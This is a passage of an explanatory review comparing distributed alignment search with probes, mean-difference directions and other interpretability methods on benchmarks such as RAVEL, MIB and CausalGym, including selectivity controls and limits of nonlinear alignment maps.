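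The two boundary algorithms beat their random baselines by far more than the other two did. They also produced a clearer pattern over layers and tokens, with high scores in a few places and near zero elsewhere. Successful alignments needed a few hundred of the 4,096 dimensions (5–10%) for each variable, whereas researchers usually test a single dimension for syntactic features.

The rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, so overfitting is a concern, and DAS can find some apparent structure even in untrained networks. Wu and colleagues tested for overfitting by checking whether alignments transferred to new settings. An alignment trained on the range from 5.49 to 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 0.94 there and 0.95 on the range from 2.51 to 5.51. The IIA fell from 0.86 to 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the prompt and when they asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and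 "no". These results make it unlikely that the alignment had only memorised its training pairs.

They also say that an IIA of 100% would show that the algorithm correctly describes the network, though other algorithms might too. A low IIA doesn't show that the structure is missing, because the network may encode the variable nonlinearly or the researcher may have proposed the wrong algorithm.

Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, gave six open models sentences in which a technician goes by "they" and a customer by "she", followed by a blank that refers to the technician. A model could fill the blank by retrieving the pronoun bound to the technician, by repeating the most recent pronoun, or by following the stereotype for the occupation. Boundless DAS found a subspace for each of these mechanisms in every model. On the sentences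 designed to isolate binding, the subspaces for binding, stereotype and recency scored 0.93, 1.00 and 0.95 in Qwen2.5-7B, so it was impossible to tell from the scores alone which mechanism was at work. Trinley and colleagues then froze each subspace and tested it on the other sets of sentences, and found that recency was separable but binding and stereotype overlapped heavily. They also report that a mixture of the three mechanisms accounts for 91–99.5% of the models' behaviour, but they fitted that mixture with full swaps, so the figure is weak evidence about the subspaces that DAS found.

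### Benchmarks beyond syntax

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that compares DAS with other methods on Llama-2-7B, using facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, if the base is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source is a sentence about Tokyo, swapping the subspace for "continent" should change the answer to "Asia", while the same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score measures how often the intended attribute changes, the Iso score measures how often the other attributes stay the same, and the Disentangle score is the average of the two.

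| Method | What guides the search | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full swap | Nothing | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Variance of the activations | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Reconstruction of the activations | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | Effect of swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | Effect of swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
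| Multi-task DAS | Effect of swaps, including on other attributes | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS led the probe by 7.7 points on unseen entities and 6.4 on unseen prompts, and led the sparse autoencoder by 7.9 and 10.5. Unlike an ordinary classifier, the probe is trained to find a set of directions whose removal makes the attribute as hard as possible for a linear classifier to recover, which resembles the repeated probing in the BERT studies. Huang and colleagues did not test a mean-difference direction, so the RAVEL results don't show whether that simpler method would have matched DAS.

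Ordinary DAS optimises only the Cause score, and intervening on the subspace it found for any attribute of a city also changed the continent and the time zone. Multi-task DAS adds a loss term for every attribute that should not change, and it separated most attributes better while using about 4% of the activation's dimensions. All five supervised methods failed to separate some pairs, such as country and language, and Huang and colleagues take this as evidence about how the model organises the facts. Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score. Agreement experiments that score only the verb have no counterpart to Iso, so a number direction could disturb other properties of the sentence without lowering its score.

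*MIB*, by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), makes a similar comparison on newer models, with variables from multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and a task about who gave what to whom. It compares DAS with masks that select neurons, principal components or sparse-autoencoder features by the effect of swapping them, but does not include probes or mean differences. On multiple-choice school science questions, with the position of the correct answer as the variable, DAS had an average IIA of 76% over the layers of Gemma-2-2B, compared with 63% for neurons, 54% for sparse-autoencoder features and 43% for the full swap. In Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding figures were 74%, 69%, 55% and 47%.

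The results for the answer token were less one-sided. DAS had the best average in Gemma (88%, against 82% for neurons), but in the best single layer the full swap scored 100%, neurons 99% and DAS 94%. DAS has little to separate out when a layer holds little besides the variable in question.

Mueller and colleagues find DAS's overall lead unsurprising, because it is the only method in the comparison that learns its features by training against the high-level model. Both benchmarks score methods with interchange interventions, the operation that DAS trains on. Testing on new entities and prompts guards against memorised pairs but doesn't remove this advantage. The advantage is fair if "used" means "has the right effect under intervention", since DAS then optimises the thing that matters. But a trained swap might produce the right output by a route the model doesn't normally take, and readers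 who suspect this will want other evidence.

DAS fails on some tasks, which counts against the idea that it can produce any effect at will. In two-digit addition, it reached an average IIA of only 56% in Gemma and 54% in Llama for the variable for carrying the one, though it still beat the alternatives. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, trained Boundless DAS to find the carry in four-digit problems in two versions of a model. The swaps produced the exact intended answer on only 1.6% and 12.5% of held-out problems, and the rates were similarly low on the tuning problems (3.1% and 9.4%).

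### Finding where an alignment holds

An IIA between chance and perfection is ambiguous, because the alignment may be roughly right for all inputs, or exact for some and useless for others. The score also has sampling error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies a standard bound under which 1,000 randomly drawn pairs determine an IIA only to within about 4 percentage points at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the researcher chose the sample size in advance instead of stopping when the score looked good. The paper proposes intervals that stay valid under repeated checking, and a way to sample more heavily where failures appear without biasing the average.

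Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for structure in the failures of an alignment, which can come from DAS or any other method. They keep only the inputs that the model handles correctly and build a graph in which each input is a point. They connect two inputs if swapping works with either one as the base and the other as the source. A group in which at least 98% of pairs are connected is a region of inputs where the alignment holds. To check that the groups are not an accident of the sample, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

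Li and colleagues first tried this on GPT-2 small after training it to compute (*p* and *q*) or *r*. DAS found a direction for the final answer at an early token with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs by whether "*p* and *q*" was true. When it was false, the answer was *r*, so a direction that carried only *r* could not be distinguished from one that carried the answer. The researchers then added "*p* and *q*" to the algorithm as a separate variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the whole structure of the computation.

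On a real task, they tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct answers questions like "Who filled a cup?" by tracking the position of the relevant group of words in a list of ten. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The hypothesis held for the first three groups and the last, but failed for the six in between. The test used full swaps, so the failure came from the hypothesis, not from DAS training. A number direction could have similar gaps. For instance, it could work for nouns that add "-s" but not for "children", and the average would not show this.

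On RAVEL, they found that a multi-task DAS subspace for the language spoken in a city had an IIA of 14.3% on held-out data in Llama-3.1-8B, but about 98% among English-speaking cities and again among Spanish-speaking ones. When both cities are English-speaking, however, the swap should change nothing, so a subspace with no effect would also score well. A high score within a group is informative only if the variable takes different values there, as *r* did in the logic task. For subject number, a group of inputs would have to include both singular and plural subjects before its score could support the alignment.

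## What the benchmark on agreement, filler-gap and related constructions found

CausalGym applies DAS, a probe and the mean difference to the same syntactic minimal pairs and tests them with the same one-dimensional swap. RAVEL and MIB left out the mean-difference direction and did not cover syntax. Arora and colleagues released CausalGym as a preprint in February 2024 and presented it that August at the ACL conference, where it won an Outstanding Paper Award. The preprint's appendices list every method's score on every task in nine Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

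### Tasks, data and score

Besides agreement, filler-gap dependencies, negative polarity items and garden paths, the 29 tasks cover reflexives, gross syntactic state and clefts. In the reflexive tasks, "The farmer behind the actors embarrassed" calls for "himself", and "The farmers behind the actors embarrassed" calls for "themselves". The tasks on gross syntactic state test whether the model keeps track of being inside a subordinate clause. "While the lawyers lost the plans" still needs a main clause, so "they" can follow, whereas "The lawyers lost the plans" is complete and can end with a period. In the cleft tasks, "What the young man did was" calls for a verb such as "make", while the paired word for "What the young man ate was" is "for". Many tasks also have a harder version, in which a phrase or clause separates the words that depend on each other.

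For each task, Arora and colleagues sampled 200 pairs and added the same pairs with base and source swapped, for a total of 400 training examples. This balances the labels and makes the comparison fairer to the methods that don't train on pairs. They built the 100 test examples the same way from another 50 pairs, and no test sentence occurs in the training set. Each method produces a direction for every layer and every region of the template, where a region is a word or short phrase such as "that" or "the managers".

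The seven methods are DAS, the probe, the mean difference, LDA, a random direction, principal component analysis (PCA) and *k*-means. The last two use no labels. PCA takes the direction along which the training activations vary most, and *k*-means sorts the activations into two clusters and takes the difference between their centres. Arora and colleagues also report the full swap as a reference.

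A method's score on a task is its largest log odds-ratio across regions in each layer, averaged over layers. If a method scores 0.2, 3.0 and 1.1 in the three regions of one layer, that layer contributes 3.0. Taking the maximum over regions allows for a feature that moves from token to token, and averaging over layers favours methods that work at every depth over those that work very well at one. Boguraev and colleagues, in their study of filler-gap constructions, took the maximum over layers because they wanted to know where the feature had its greatest effect. The same directions would score higher under that rule, so numbers from the two studies are not comparable.

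Arora and colleagues trained DAS for 100 updates, one pass through the 400 examples in batches of four. Its scores depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In the tuning experiments, DAS scored 1.63 on pythia-14m and 5.57 on pythia-70m with the rate that Wu and colleagues had suggested. Arora and colleagues adopted a rate five times higher, which raised the scores to 3.91 and 7.55. At that rate, 25 updates were enough for a score of 7.21 on pythia-70m. The size of DAS's lead therefore depends on the training settings, but on pythia-70m it scored twice as high as the best probe even at the lower rate.

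### The overall averages

The table gives the average over all 29 tasks. Task accuracy is how often the unaltered model prefers the correct one of two words, so 50% is chance. For models above 70 million parameters, the probe column shows the result for the better of two penalties.

| Model | Task accuracy | DAS | Full swap | Probe | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-14m | 62% | 3.94 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.04 |
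| pythia-31m | 74% | 5.82 | 2.44 | 2.22 | 1.80 |
| pythia-70m | 77% | 7.60 | 2.81 | 2.70 | 2.12 |
| pythia-160m | 82% | 7.93 | 3.17 | 3.13 | 2.23 |
| pythia-410m | 86% | 10.24 | 4.16 | 3.69 | 3.22 |
| pythia-1b | 86% | 10.74 | 4.23 | 3.66 | 3.17 |
| pythia-1.4b | 88% | 9.58 | 4.11 | 3.48 | 3.06 |
| pythia-2.8b | 88% | 8.88 | 4.38 | 3.72 | 3.19 |
| pythia-6.9b | 89% | 9.95 | 4.20 | 3.42 | 2.91 |

The remaining methods did worse. On pythia-6.9b, *k*-means scored 1.87, PCA 1.81, LDA 0.27 and the random direction 0.01. All eight methods rank in the same order in every model, with DAS first and the random direction last.

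These gaps are very large because the scores are on a log scale. A score of 3.42 means that the swap multiplies the odds in favour of the source's word by about 31, a score of 4.20 by about 67, and a score of 9.95 by about 21,000. Scores mostly rise with model size up to pythia-1b and then level off. This trend probably reflects the models more than the methods, because reversing a model's preference changes the odds more when the model is more confident in the right word.

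Better tuning of the probe's penalty would probably not close its gap with DAS. Arora and colleagues extrapolated the penalty from the three smallest models to the others. For pythia-6.9b they tried λ = 10⁶ and λ = 10⁷, and the weaker penalty scored higher, as it did in five of the six larger models. An even weaker one might have scored higher still. But on pythia-70m, the best penalty raised the probe's score by only about 1 point over no penalty, and on pythia-6.9b the probe trails DAS by 6.5 points.

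### Scores by construction

The averages don't show how sharply scores differ between constructions. These scores are for pythia-6.9b, averaged over the tasks in each group, with the probe at λ = 10⁶.

| Construction | Tasks | DAS | Probe | Mean difference | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (number and gender) | 4 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Reflexives | 3 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
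| Filler-gap dependencies | 6 | 9.3 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Negative polarity items | 4 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Clefts | 2 | 13.9 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Garden paths | 6 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Gross syntactic state | 4 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

On agreement, DAS, the probe and the full swap scored nearly the same. In sentences that start like "The guard that the customers hated", the probe beat DAS by 6.16 to 5.82. On reflexives, which also depend on the subject's number or gender, the full swap matched DAS. These seven tasks are about a quarter of the benchmark but account for only 2% of DAS's total lead over the probe. Anyone who tested the methods on grammatical number alone, as most earlier studies did, would conclude that the choice between DAS and a probe hardly matters.

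On the other constructions, DAS scored far higher than the probe, but the probe's low score does not always mean that it missed the feature. On filler-gap sentences and negative polarity items, the probe scored 95% and 97% as high as the full swap, which replaces the whole activation. DAS beat the probe there by scoring higher than the full swap, which is possible because a one-dimensional swap can create an activation that neither sentence produces. On garden paths and gross syntactic state, the probe scored only 58% and 51% as high as the full swap. In those cases it does seem to miss something that the model uses, perhaps because the relevant difference takes up more than one dimension.

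The mean difference matches the probe on filler-gap sentences and negative polarity items but scores well below it on agreement and reflexives. This may be because of the kind of word that differs between the paired sentences. Filler-gap pairs differ in function words such as "that" and "what", so the averages of the two classes differ in little else. Agreement pairs differ in a noun, which leaves more room for accidental differences that a moderately regularised probe can suppress. The effect of a stronger penalty supports this explanation. Increasing λ tenfold, which pushes the probe towards the mean difference, changed its scores on filler-gap and negative polarity tasks by at most 0.05 but lowered its agreement average from 4.6 to 3.8.

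PCA, which doesn't use labels, never scored above 0.56 on agreement and reflexives, because number is a small part of what distinguishes one noun from another. But on the two tasks with "ever", it scored 5.99 and 6.55, about as well as the probe. In the published examples of those tasks, the last word before "ever" is always "has", so its activation probably varies mainly with whether the sentence began with "No".

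LDA's scores are harder to explain. LDA scored 2.22 and 2.10 on the two tasks with agreement across a relative clause but 0.04 on the one with agreement across a prepositional phrase, although all three test the number of the subject.

DAS's scores also depend on the contrast. In nine tasks (the agreement and reflexive tasks and the two garden-path tasks with pairs such as "slept" and "shot"), both alternatives are nouns, names or ordinary verbs. DAS averaged 4.6 on these and 12.4 on the other 20, most of which contrast function words or the presence and absence of a word or comma. The probe averaged 3.7 and 3.3. One possible reason for the gap in DAS's scores is that a contrast between two fixed words produces nearly the same difference between base and source in every pair, so DAS can fit a direction to that difference. With nouns, the difference changes from pair to pair, and a single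 direction has to work for all of them.

### High scores where the model fails the task

In filler_gap_embed_4, the filler is four clauses away from its gap. The example begins "I know what the mother said the friend remarked", adds two more clauses of the same kind and ends in "your friend sent". As in the shorter pairs, a period can come next if the sentence has "what", but "him" should come next if it has "that". Pythia-6.9b chose the correct next word 52% of the time, so it barely distinguished the two sentences. Accordingly, the probe and the full swap both scored 0.32, which means they multiplied the odds by 1.4. DAS scored 4.44, which means it multiplied them by 85.

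No Pythia model did better than 54% on this task. The clearest case is pythia-160m, where DAS scored 4.33 even though accuracy was 50% and the full swap and the probe scored only 0.02 and 0.03. The smallest model, pythia-14m, gave a stranger result on sentences such as "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has", where the choice is between "ever" and "never". The model was right only 38% of the time, and the probe and the full swap each scored 0.10, but DAS scored 5.50.

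DAS cannot be detecting a distinction that the model makes in these sentences, because the model makes almost none. On a charitable reading, DAS found a real filler direction that the model uses in shorter sentences (pythia-6.9b is right 95% of the time on the easier task filler_gap_subj) but fails to carry across four clauses. Alternatively, 100 updates may be enough to find some direction that raises the probability of a period, whatever the model normally does with that direction. The raw scores fit both explanations. Arora and colleagues designed control tasks with arbitrary next words to tell the two apart, and on the larger models DAS no longer outperforms the probe once the control score is subtracted.

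The averages do not depend on these cases. Pythia-6.9b was below 60% accuracy on only three tasks, and without them DAS averages 10.1, the full swap 4.5 and the probe 3.7. The problem is much more serious for pythia-14m, which was below 60% on 15 of the 29 tasks.

### How the features travel and when they appear

Arora and colleagues also used DAS to follow two features through pythia-1b, whose developers saved copies during training. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", which calls for "any" next, the negation first affects the output through the activation at "No". In early layers the feature moves to "that", in middle layers to "has", and in later layers to "landed", where the model predicts the next word. The filler-gap feature takes a similarly indirect route in "My friend reported who the uncle forged the painting with the help of".

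Information took a longer route through the sentence as training went on. After 1,000 training steps, swaps had an effect at the alternating word ("No" or "The") and at the main verb, but hardly anywhere between. By step 2,000, "has" had become important in the middle layers, and the alternating word mattered only in the early layers. By step 3,000, "that" had also become important. The filler-gap route took longer to form. At step 2,000 it consisted of the filler, the "the" after it and the final token, and it included the main verb only after step 10,000. Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learned in discrete stages, first moving information directly from the alternating word to the output and then adding intermediate stops.

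The evidence is stronger for the order of events than for how abruptly they happened. On the negation task the stages are 1,000 steps apart, so a gradual change within that interval would look sudden. DAS also found some effect in pythia-1b before any training, which makes the size of its scores at early steps hard to interpret. The claim about stages relies instead on which tokens mattered, and probing largely agreed with DAS about that.

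### How far the results reach

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only English sentences, one family of models and one-dimensional directions. The nine Pythia models were all trained on the same data in the same order, so their identical rankings are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be. Using only one dimension may have hurt the probe most on gross syntactic state, where it fell furthest short of the full swap. It also leaves open how nonlinear methods, or methods with more dimensions, would compare on syntax.

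*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) rebuilds the six number-agreement tasks, three with verbs and three with reflexives, so that base and source differ only in the subject's number. It adds a control set in which they differ only in the subject's lemma (its dictionary word), such as "guard" and "farmer". The rebuilding suggests that an original pair could differ in the noun itself as well as its number. If so, a full swap in the original tasks also transfers the noun's identity, and even a one-dimensional swap might transfer part of it.

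Later studies have reused parts of CausalGym. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026), a study of islands (structures that normally block a filler from being linked to a gap inside them), uses CausalGym's log odds-ratio with one-dimensional DAS. It looks for directions in attention head outputs, feed-forward activations and whole-layer outputs. For every DAS direction, it trains a control on the same pairs with flipped labels, and it repeats each training run with five random seeds. Boguraev and colleagues also use DAS in their study of multilingual models and evaluate it on 100 held-out minimal pairs. Their work extends DAS beyond English, but not the comparison between methods.

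*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a new comparison. It runs probe-guided interventions on CausalGym's tasks and on agreement sentences from Wikipedia, using a LLaMA model as well as Pythia-70m. One of the methods it tests nudges the activation until a probe changes its prediction. It then checks whether the edit changed the feature with a classifier that wasn't used in the intervention, so a good result shows that the feature's new value can be decoded. CausalGym's score instead measures how the edit changes the model's next-word prediction.

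No one appears to have rerun all seven methods on a newer family of models yet. One obstacle is that Arora and colleagues wrote their code for the architecture that Pythia uses and warn that it will probably need changes for others. The ranking therefore remains a 2024 result about small English models. The near-tie on agreement has the most support from other work, since the studies of BERT also found that classifier directions control the verb.

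## Does the advantage survive a control for flexibility?

DAS trains its direction to change the model's next word, so it might produce a large effect whether or not the model uses the feature. Its high scores on tasks that the models fail suggest it might. One way to measure the problem is to test DAS on a task with arbitrary answers.

### Control tasks for probes

The same worry came up in probing research a few years earlier. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe that predicts parts of speech shows that the activations encode them, or only that the probe has learned to tag words from its training data. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word occurred, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. A probe can learn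 this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

On the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron, a small neural network with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Its accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because it could learn almost any labelling of words. It also tended to tag words in company names, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, which is harder for a linear probe.

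Selectivity can change how we judge a model as well as a probe. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but their selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Probes on a version of ELMo with untrained recurrent layers were 96.3% accurate, almost matching those on the trained second layer, but their selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained version relied much more on recognising individual words.

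Low selectivity does not establish that a feature is missing. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, it leaves researchers unable to tell whether the probe relied on the intended feature or on something spurious. The control score may also depend on the activations, not just the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other results pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the control's assumption that activations hold nothing that would help with random labels.

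### From random tags to "dog" and "give"

Wu and colleagues found that a variant of DAS had a substantial effect even in a model with random weights, and also when the target words had nothing to do with the task. No mechanism for the task should exist in either case. Even an untrained network produces different activations for "author" and "authors", and its later layers turn activations into next-word probabilities, so gradient descent may find a direction that links the difference between the words to those probabilities.

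Arora and colleagues therefore built control tasks for interventions. They could not copy Hewitt and Liang's design exactly, because in their own sentences the varying word alone determines the class. Instead, they followed Wu and colleagues in keeping the two classes and replacing the expected next words with unrelated ones. In the gender task, for example, the target after "John walked because" is "dog" instead of "he", and the target after "Jane walked because" is "give" instead of "she". DAS then trains a direction that should make the model switch between "dog" and "give".

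Selectivity here is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus the log odds-ratio on the control task at the same layer and region. Arora and colleagues take the largest difference in each layer and average these over layers. Suppose a method scores 6 at the subject and 4 at the verb on the real task, and 5 and 1 on the control task. The differences are 1 and 3, so the layer's selectivity is 3, although the best real score exceeds the best control score by only 1. Subtracting a selectivity from a raw score in the published tables therefore doesn't recover the control score.

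Subtracting selectivity from the raw score gives a lower limit on the control score, because the largest difference between raw and control scores in a layer is never smaller than the largest raw score minus the largest control score. In pythia-6.9b, DAS has an average raw score of 9.95 and a selectivity of 2.48, so its control score must average at least 7.47. DAS thus changed the odds between two arbitrary words by a factor of more than 1,700.

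### Selectivity in the Pythia models

The table shows selectivity averaged over all 29 tasks. For models above 70 million parameters, the probe column again uses the better of two penalties.

| Model | DAS | Probe | Mean difference | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-14m | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 | 1.58 |
| pythia-31m | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.03 | 2.63 |
| pythia-70m | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 | 2.77 |
| pythia-160m | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 | 3.36 |
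| pythia-410m | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 | 4.45 |
| pythia-1b | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 | 4.29 |
| pythia-1.4b | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 | 4.40 |
| pythia-2.8b | 2.57 | 4.15 | 3.31 | 4.67 |
| pythia-6.9b | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 | 4.36 |

On this measure, DAS has a small lead in the two smallest models and almost none at pythia-70m. The probe leads from pythia-160m upward, and the mean difference also beats DAS from pythia-1.4b upward. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's raw advantage comes from its access to the model's output during training.

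The averages again hide large differences between constructions. These are the selectivities for pythia-6.9b, with the probe at λ = 10⁶.

| Construction | DAS | Probe | Mean difference | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (number and gender) | 3.7 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Reflexives | 2.7 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Negative polarity items | 1.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
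| Clefts | 2.2 | 10.3 | 4.0 | 12.2 |
| Garden paths | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Gross syntactic state | 4.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

DAS stays ahead on garden paths and gross syntactic state, where the probe's raw score fell furthest short of the full swap. This supports the earlier suspicion that the probe misses something there that the model uses. Clefts and negative polarity items, which make up six of the 29 tasks, account for 89% of the probe's total lead over DAS. On the other 23 tasks, the probe averages 2.9 and DAS 2.7.

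Negative polarity items give the strongest reason to doubt DAS's raw scores. DAS had a raw average of 12.7 on them, so its control score must be at least 11.5. It could link "No" and "The" to "dog" and "give" almost as strongly as to the real words. The contrast between "No" and "The" is fixed, which probably makes it easy to fit a direction to any target.

### What the control measures for a probe

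The probe's selectivity is higher than its raw score on pythia-6.9b (3.79 against 3.42) and more than twice its raw score on clefts (10.3 against 4.5). Subtracting a control score raises a result only if the control score is negative, so at the sites behind these scores, swapping along the probe direction must have moved the odds of "dog" and "give" the wrong way.

This can happen because the control doesn't test the probe's flexibility. Renaming the next words leaves the two classes of activations unchanged, so the probe returns the same direction, and the control only measures whether that direction shifts the odds between "dog" and "give". The syntactic features themselves can affect those odds. "What the young man did was" leads naturally to a verb such as "give", while "What the young man ate was" leads to a noun phrase. "Give" is also the form that agrees with a plural subject. If the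 control assigns "dog" to the class that makes "give" more natural, a direction that carries the real feature will score below zero. This is probably what happened with clefts and agreement.

The choice of which class gets "dog" is arbitrary, and swapping the two words reverses the sign of the log odds-ratio for a fixed direction. The average over both assignments is therefore exactly zero at every site, so selectivity equals the raw score. With this averaging, the probe would have a selectivity of 3.42 on pythia-6.9b, with 4.5 on clefts and 4.6 on agreement. It would still exceed DAS's 2.48 and lead in the same five groups of constructions. However, DAS's selectivity might also change, since DAS would train different directions for the reverse assignment, and CausalGym reports results for only one assignment.

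### Two readings of DAS's low selectivity

Arora and colleagues attribute most of DAS's raw lead to its flexibility. A method that can map any contrast to arbitrary words such as "dog" and "give" will also score highly on "is" and "are", so a high score is weak evidence that the model uses the direction. The relevant measure is how much a method's score on the real words exceeds its score on arbitrary words, and the probe usually does better on it.

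On a more lenient reading, selectivity measures the method rather than the direction it found on the real task. Suppose DAS and the probe found the same direction for subject number, with a log odds-ratio of 5. On the control, the probe keeps this direction and scores 0, so its selectivity is 5. DAS trains a new direction for "dog" and "give" that scores 4, so its selectivity is 1. The selectivities differ even though the direction for number and its role in the model are the same in both cases.

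A rough calculation suggests that DAS would trail on this measure even in a model that does use the feature. Let *d* be the difference between the source and base activations. Let *u* be the gradient of the log odds, which points the way a small change in the activation raises the odds of the source's word fastest, and whose length gives the rate. If the later layers respond in proportion to the change, the full swap scores *d*·*u*, and a swap along a direction *a* scores

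(*d*·*a*)(*u*·*a*)

The largest score a unit direction can reach is (|*d*||*u*| + *d*·*u*)/2. If all pairs differ in the same way, the mean-difference direction lies along *d* and scores *d*·*u*, the same as the full swap.

Suppose *d*·*u* is 4 and |*d*||*u*| is 16. DAS can reach 10, while the mean difference scores 4. For the control, suppose that the later layers are equally sensitive to "dog" and "give", but that the feature does not naturally affect them, so the dot product is 0. DAS can still reach 8, while the mean difference scores 0. Subtracting the control scores gives DAS a selectivity of 2 and the mean difference a selectivity of 4, although the model passes on the same feature in both cases.

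These invented numbers are close to the averages for pythia-6.9b, where DAS has a raw score of 9.95 and a selectivity of 2.48, and the full swap has a raw score of 4.20 and a selectivity of 4.36. The fit is looser for smaller models and for individual constructions, and effects this large are unlikely to stay proportional to the change. Still, the calculation weakens any argument that a direction is wrong because it is less selective than the probe's.

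DAS's selectivity also doesn't match the model's behaviour. Pythia-6.9b chooses the correct word 90% of the time on filler_gap_hierarchy, in which sentences such as "The fact that the brother said who the friend trusted" call for "was", and 52% of the time on filler_gap_embed_4. Yet DAS's selectivity is lower on the first task (0.43) than on the second (0.93). The probe's selectivity is higher on the first task (2.04 against 0.21), and so is DAS's raw score (9.95 against 4.44). Positive selectivity on a task the model fails may be partly noise, because taking the largest difference in each layer favours chance differences above zero.

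A raw DAS score of 5 or 10 doesn't show that a model uses a feature, because DAS can often score nearly as high with arbitrary words. Low selectivity still leaves open whether the model relies on the direction DAS found for the real words.

### Flipped labels

The flipped-label controls in *Causal Drawbridges* are also trained directions, but they keep the real next words. The study subtracts each control's log odds-ratio from that of its DAS direction to separate the model's own mechanism from the mere fact that the labels can be told apart. In one example, a direction at the word "and" in layer 6 of GPT-2 scored 5.03 higher than its control.

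If flipping the labels means exchanging the two target words, the control direction must make a value from a "what" sentence push the model towards the word that follows "that". This avoids the problem with "dog" and "give", whose grammar suits some constructions better than others. In the proportional approximation, the best direction for the flipped labels scores (|*d*||*u*| − *d*·*u*)/2, which is 6 in the example above. Subtracting that from DAS's 10 leaves 4, the effect of the full swap, because the flexible part of the score, |*d*||*u*|/2, appears in both terms and cancels.

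Training may not find the best control direction. When the base is a "that" sentence, the flipped label is the word that already fits the base. If the model gives this word a probability of 0.8, the loss starts at 0.22, whereas a real DAS run whose target word has a probability of 0.1 starts at 2.30. A direction that does nothing already achieves a low loss, so the gradient is small and the control may score lower than it could have. The reported difference would then overstate DAS's advantage.

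The flipped control would also be useless for comparing DAS with a probe. A fixed direction's score on flipped labels is the negative of its raw score, so subtracting the control score always gives twice the raw score. *Causal Drawbridges* uses the control only to judge DAS directions, and there it is probably fairer than a control that uses arbitrary words.

### How much depends on the linear restriction

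DAS becomes far more flexible when it isn't restricted to one-dimensional swaps. Ordinary DAS learns a rotation, but in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) study causal abstraction with any invertible function as the alignment map. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some such function aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm. The assumptions are, roughly, that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can still produce every output. A sufficiently complex function can treat each activation as a separate case and rearrange the space until every swap gives the answer the algorithm requires.

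They tested this by repeating Geiger and colleagues' experiments on pairs of matching objects with more complex maps. The first layer was no longer easier to align than the later ones, and networks with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy above 80%.

They then studied Pythia models on indirect object identification, in which the model should complete "When Anna and Tom went home, Tom gave the keys to" with "Anna". Their maps reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights. The maps could also align the algorithm with the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. But the map needed for a perfect alignment became simpler as training went on.

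Sutter and colleagues say that the problem does not arise if the alignment maps are linear. But this restriction rests on an assumption about how networks encode information, and they cite evidence that some concepts have nonlinear encodings. Without the assumption, there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) is more favorable to linearity. It reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model encodes a causal variable nonlinearly, although some features need several dimensions. It also reports that neuroscientists commonly fit linear maps from brain activity to models, but that some consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

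The theorem therefore does not show that linear DAS can align anything with anything, and the method's failures on two-digit addition are evidence that it can't. CausalGym's control does show that linear DAS is flexible enough to affect its scores. These results are compatible because a perfect alignment requires the right output for every swap, whereas a log odds-ratio rises with any shift towards the target word. In CausalGym, the two classes of sentences also really differ, and DAS only has to connect that difference to a new pair of words. Swapping along more dimensions should make this easier, so a control score for one direction is weak evidence about a subspace of several hundred dimensions.

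### A control that could settle the question

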